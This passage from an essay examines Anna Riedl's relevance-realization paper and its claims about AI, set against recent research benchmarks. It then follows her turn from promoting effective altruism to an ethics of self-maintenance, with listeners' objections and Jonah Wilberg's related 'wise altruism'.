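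Neither Riedl nor her co-authors are known to have replied to the review. Jaeger has restated the position on the podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, where he gave judgment, creativity and feelings as his own examples of things people do that are not computational. Later writers have mostly extended the theory without testing the paper's claim about computation. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, for instance, treats meaning as information that affects whether a living system survives and flourishes, and builds an evolutionary account of cognition on that idea.

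### What follows for AI

Riedl and her co-authors make two separate claims about AI. The first is that programs don't deal with relevance as organisms do, because they have no needs of their own. The second is that programs cannot do some things at all. They write that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules do not already contain "explicitly or implicitly", and they call the hope of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". The word "implicitly" makes the second claim hard to test, because any success could be attributed to something implicit in a program's training.

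Research is a fair place to look for evidence, because a scientist with limited time has to judge which experiments matter. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where a score of 2 would mean reaching the same result in half the time.

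That is hard to reconcile with any general claim that algorithms cannot judge what is worth trying. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied both the problem and, through the coding agent, a score for each attempt, so they had already done much of the framing. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this result does little to support Riedl and her co-authors' view.

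In another test, closer to the paper's concern, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the harder version. In almost every run, both models made their own test sets to estimate their performance. Opus 5.0 often chose public data to match its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Making a measure of success when none is supplied is at least a modest case of making an ill-defined problem better defined.

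Results from office work are less favourable to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) described tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, that require gathering context as well as producing an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in October. In November, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. Jaffe and Sherburn saw something similar when they compared transcripts. In the strongest human runs, people measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored smaller improvements, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

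These results suggest that models do worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as success, which is roughly the weakness one would expect from the 2024 paper's argument. They don't suggest a fixed barrier, though. Fable 5.2 scored 82% in Epoch's November tests, and an inexperienced employee may also miss the main finding in a set of data.

Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) have built software based on the theory. *Realize What Matters* cites the 2024 paper for the idea that relevance emerges through continued interaction with an environment. In their system, a language model writes notes on what each document contributes to a question, then rereads every document using its notes on the others. In their example from *Dracula*, a newspaper report of a dead helmsman doesn't reveal who he was on first reading. After the model has also read the ship's log, in which the captain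 plans to tie himself to the wheel, it identifies the helmsman as the captain and one of Dracula's victims.

On two benchmarks that require combining information from many documents, the system beat its strongest competitors by about 20 percentage points on one and 8 on the other. This shows that a program can revise what it treats as relevant as it takes in more information, which is a large part of what relevance realization was meant to explain. It doesn't refute the claim that organisms frame problems in a way no algorithm can, because people still supplied the question and the documents.

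None of these systems makes its own parts or dies if it gets an answer wrong, so the claim that AI doesn't deal with relevance as organisms do still stands, and better scores could hardly overturn it. The claim about what AI can do is harder to defend. Riedl and her co-authors name no specific task at which a program must fail because it isn't alive, and without one it is hard to tell a permanent limit from a temporary weakness.

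### Riedl's own views on AI

For more detail on AI, the joint paper refers readers to an article Jaeger wrote alone, which describes AI as "algorithmic mimicry". Riedl shares responsibility for the joint paper's conclusions, but not for Jaeger's other statements.

Her conversation with Balázs Kégl in September 2024 lasted an hour and three quarters and was largely about this subject. According to the *I, scientist* show notes, they discussed how organisms differ from algorithms that learn by reward, and whether a designer could give a machine the goal of preserving itself. They also discussed a circularity argument that relevance realization cannot be learned, and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves beyond human control. The notes list topics and questions without her answers, so they are only evidence of what interested her.

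Riedl has no known statements on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), the risk of an AI catastrophe or regulation, and the 2024 paper doesn't establish her views on them. Someone who believes that AI has no goals of its own might worry less that it will turn against people, but could still fear what it does with goals that people give it.

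## Her criticism of effective altruism and her alternative

In the 2024 paper, Riedl and her co-authors argued that the most basic norm of any organism is to keep itself alive. By January 2025 she was building an ethics on much the same idea and using it to criticise effective altruism, which she had promoted for years.

### From promoter to critic

In 2021 Riedl was still speaking for EA. In May she discussed EA and bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time, knowledge and mental capacity, on the podcast Future Fossils. Kuper-Smith's interview with her on the BJKS Podcast also had EA in its title.

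The complexity meetup that she and Spartz started that autumn is the earliest public sign that she thought EA was missing something. In *Economics can be harder than rocket science*, Michael Hinge called the meetup one of the more fascinating talks of the conference, but added that many people in EA were already using complexity science. The reading list Riedl posted afterwards included a review of *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott's book about grand government schemes that failed because planners ignored local knowledge. At this stage she seems to have wanted to improve EA's methods, not to replace its aim.

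Her comments on the EA Forum, where she posts as annaleptikon, are consistent with this. Replying to a review of a book critical of EA, she regretted that its politics sounded closed-minded and wrote that there were many valid arguments "to criticize EA on its own terms". Criticizing EA this way means accepting its goal of doing the most good while disputing how to reach it.

In another, more personal comment, Riedl recommended Logan Strohl's essay on burnout in EA and an essay by Tyler Alterman, and wrote that both were "close to my own experience". Strohl thinks people burn out when they serve the values they believe they should have and neglect the ones they do have. Alterman describes how he came to treat everything in his life as a means to helping others, and how he learned to value love and dancing for their own sake again. Strohl's post dates from January 2023, so Riedl wrote the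 comment after she had become a full-time organiser, and perhaps after she had stopped being one.

By 2025 her criticism extended to EA's goal itself. Introducing their second conversation in *The Ethics of Self-Organization* (2025), Dempsey wrote that popular EA answers to the question of how to do the most good can help in some ways but may be "radically misframing the issue in others". In Riedl's view of rationality, this is a serious charge, because careful calculation cannot fix a badly framed problem. Still, she is not known to have renounced EA, and in her undated Forum profile she offers to answer questions about its ideas.

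### Autopoiethics

Riedl's only known writing on autopoiethics is the Bluesky post of February 2025, in which she calls it "my newest theory" without explaining it. Other sources include recordings of two conversations with Dempsey, his notes on them, and what listeners wrote after her online talk in June 2025. In *Metamodern Meaning* (2025), Dempsey describes autopoiethics as a framework about how self-maintaining systems make normative decisions, and says that she uses the name provisionally. The details below are therefore partly reconstructed from his chapter titles, the listeners' reports and her earlier work.

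One chapter of the April conversation concerns ethics beyond the "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's famous phrase for a standpoint that leaves out every particular person's position. EA's comparisons come close to this standpoint, since a death in Vienna counts as much as one in Malawi. Riedl probably doubts it because of her thesis, in which she argues that things are relevant only to someone and that somebody has to frame a problem before anyone can calculate. For example, someone comparing charities in a spreadsheet has already decided which outcomes to include.

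That is true, but it doesn't rule out impartiality. A judge also has a particular background, and she can still try not to favour her relatives.

Riedl also gives priority to self-maintenance. A system that falls apart can't help anyone, so it must look after itself first. A nurse who works every night shift, for example, will eventually make mistakes or resign. Effective altruists can agree with this, since someone who wants to do the most good over forty years should also avoid burning out early. But Dempsey's chapter title refers to the "normative primacy" of self-maintenance, which suggests that self-maintenance matters in its own right and comes first.

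Biology alone can't justify this stronger claim. A cell that stops renewing itself dies, but it doesn't follow that it ought to survive, since tumours and criminal gangs also sustain themselves. Later chapters of the same conversation discuss how the self relates to others and "the other in the self", so Riedl may think that other people are part of who someone is, and that their welfare is therefore part of maintaining oneself. That would justify concern for a daughter or a neighbour better than concern for a stranger.

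Another chapter title pairs a Starbucks receipt with *Schindler's List*, presumably alluding to the end of the film, where Oskar Schindler weeps because he could have sold his car and saved ten more people. Anyone who thinks this way about every cup of coffee will always feel guilty, and Riedl seems to intend her ethics partly to give such a person permission to stop.

Jonah Wilberg hosted the June talk and discussed it afterwards under *Research Call Friday 27th June*. According to him, the approach tends to put nearby needs first because information becomes less reliable as the circle of concern widens. Someone who pays for roof repairs on another continent, for example, has to trust a chain of reports and will find out late, if ever, that something went wrong, whereas they could check a neighbour's roof themselves.

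### One donation, two approaches

Suppose a woman in Vienna has $5,500 to give. The heating has failed at a hostel for 20 refugees where she volunteers, and she had promised to help if that happened. She could spend the money on the hostel or on mosquito nets. In 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides nets, cost about $5,500.

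A donor following EA would compare the results. If a warm building makes each of the 20 residents' lives a tenth better for half a year, the repair is worth 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 year of good life. If the nets save one child who then lives another 50 years, they are worth about 50. GiveWell's estimate is rough, but it would have to be fifty times too optimistic for the two gifts to do equal good. The donor might still keep her promise, since many people in EA think promises matter, but she would think the repair does little good for its cost.

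On Riedl's approach, the donor would first ask whether she can afford to give the money at all. If giving it would leave her unable to pay her rent, she should keep it. She would then probably repair the heating, because she belongs to the hostel, knows the residents and will notice if the plumber does a bad job. She could give anything left over to people further away. However, Riedl has not published a procedure, so another reader of her ideas might choose the nets. The choice depends on how much less a distant need should count when the information about it is worse, and there is no known rule for that.

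### Objections after the June talk

One participant liked Riedl's local and personal approach but found it difficult. They wrote that EA at least simplifies ethics into formulas, whereas her approach would require people to accept uncertainty and question their own motives, and they asked how anyone could put it into practice. Robert Bunge, who teaches computing, answered with an exercise he had developed from *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. His students begin with what they love and calculate later. This may well help someone choose work they can keep doing for decades, but it is less useful to the donor in Vienna, who could care about both the residents and the child.

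Another participant felt uneasy about prioritizing the first-person perspective. They argued that most people are not enlightened and can easily present self-interest as something nobler, as false gurus do. Donald Trump, they said, may honestly believe that following his own perspective benefits every American. The participant suggested testing individual judgment in a group, as Quakers do. Someone else asked "Relevant to whom?" about relevance realization, and warned that people can hide behind a focus on the first person.

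Bunge replied that people who care only about themselves are a problem, but that love usually leads people to care about others, and that family and community are good places to practise. He asked whom people can trust if they can't trust themselves. He also admitted that some will use the same training for bad ends. His defence therefore depends on a hopeful view of human nature, which the idea of self-maintenance doesn't guarantee is justified. The Quaker remedy is only partial, because groups also look after themselves at the expense of outsiders.

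After the call, Wilberg returned to his earlier question about global problems such as climate change, which isn't confined to any one neighbourhood. He thought that people can learn to love all living things, and that autopoiethics allows them to devote a lot of energy to distant systems wherever good information and scientific models exist. They would have to stay aware of how much information gets lost on the way. He added that as the world becomes more connected, each person's survival depends more on the whole.

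These replies come from listeners, and Riedl might not accept them. Wilberg's is the most useful but the most damaging to her position. If good evidence is enough to override the priority of nearby needs, that priority is only a rule of thumb, and much of the disagreement with EA disappears. Riedl had already discussed a related difficulty in April, when she and Dempsey spent almost twelve minutes on a counter-argument from "emergent causality", roughly the influence of a larger system on its parts. For example, a hostel's heating bill depends on the world gas market, whatever the volunteers do.

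### Impartial concern without perfect knowledge

The philosopher Peter Singer considered the argument about knowledge in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), an essay that later inspired many of EA's founders. He granted that people may be better placed to judge what someone nearby needs, and that this would be a reason to help those nearby first. But he denied that distance matters in itself, and he thought relief organisations with expert observers on the spot could direct help to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could help someone on her own block.

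On this view, impartiality determines how much each person's welfare counts, but not how well anyone can measure it. An impartial donor should take poor information into account, and sometimes it will lead her to give close to home. But she has to check in each case whether the information is poor enough to change where she should give.

Riedl's best rejoinder would come from her work on large worlds. She could argue that a rough number is a small problem compared with an outcome nobody thought of, which might turn a benefit into harm. This argument is not very convincing for mosquito nets. Joseph Pryce and colleagues combined five randomised trials in 2018 and found that treated nets reduced deaths from all causes among young children by 17%. That figure includes any deaths from unforeseen side effects, at least while the trials lasted. The donor arguably knows more about the nets than about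 what the new heating will do for the residents.

The rejoinder is much stronger against EA's more speculative projects, such as attempts to influence the distant future, where nobody can run a trial and even the list of possible outcomes is a guess. Riedl's criticism therefore probably applies far more to some parts of the movement than to others. Her argument about knowledge can't by itself justify a general preference for what is near. To justify that preference, she needs the claim that a system's own upkeep comes first, which is the part of her case that most needs a written defence.

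### Wilberg's wise altruism

Two months before hosting Riedl, Wilberg used her earlier research for a proposal of his own. He announced a talk on it under the username JonahW, in *Doing Good under Radical Uncertainty* (2025), and set out the steps in his slides, *Wise Altruism*. People in EA calculate expected utility, for example from a 10% chance of making a massive difference to the risk from AI. They can try to extend this method to doubts about which moral theory or model of the world is right, but Wilberg thinks the method breaks down under radical uncertainty.

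He then turns to the Great Rationality Debate, which he treats as a dispute over how far to trust intuition. He credits Vervaeke and Riedl with integrating the two sides. In his view, formal models apply to small worlds and relevance realization to the large one. Wise altruism therefore combines EA's decision theory and science with what Vervaeke calls an ecology of practices, in which activities such as meditation, art and conversation make up for one another's weaknesses. Wigmore (2025), in *Jonah Wilberg on Wise Altruism*, calls this combination "more integral" than the formal methods EA typically uses.

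Wilberg said that Riedl's work with Vervaeke had been central to his piece. He uses it to justify treating intuition as a complement to calculation rather than a source of error. His argument doesn't depend on autopoiethics, and he keeps EA as half of his proposal, so he is a milder critic than she had become by then. Her synthesis alone can't support the other half, because even if people need more than formal models to frame a problem, it doesn't follow that meditation makes them better at choosing between charities.

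A participant in the April discussion objected that Wilberg had left out collective judgment, since well-functioning groups tend to decide better than individuals. JonahW agreed that it might deserve more emphasis, but doubted that experience and intuition are purely individual.

People in and around EA have since taken up similar ideas under the name integral altruism. *What is integral altruism?*, an introduction on the EA Forum, cites Wilberg's article on radical uncertainty and recommends giving up the search for a scientific "view from nowhere". The group drafted its principles at a meeting in summer 2025. One of them is to balance the largest possible impact with friendship, family and beauty close to home. These ideas clearly resemble Riedl's, though any influence from her is indirect. The group differs from her in that many members work in ordinary EA jobs and hope to help the movement.

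A reader called Tandena objected there that integral altruists keep widening their view and never choose. Tandena wrote that all metrics are flawed, but that acting at all means accepting this. One of the organisers replied that the group wants more options to choose from and that the best method depends on the person and the problem. That is reasonable, but a donor with one sum of money still has to decide which method suits her case. The organiser could have answered Tandena better with an example, ideally one in which the wider view led somebody to a good choice that EA's methods would have missed.
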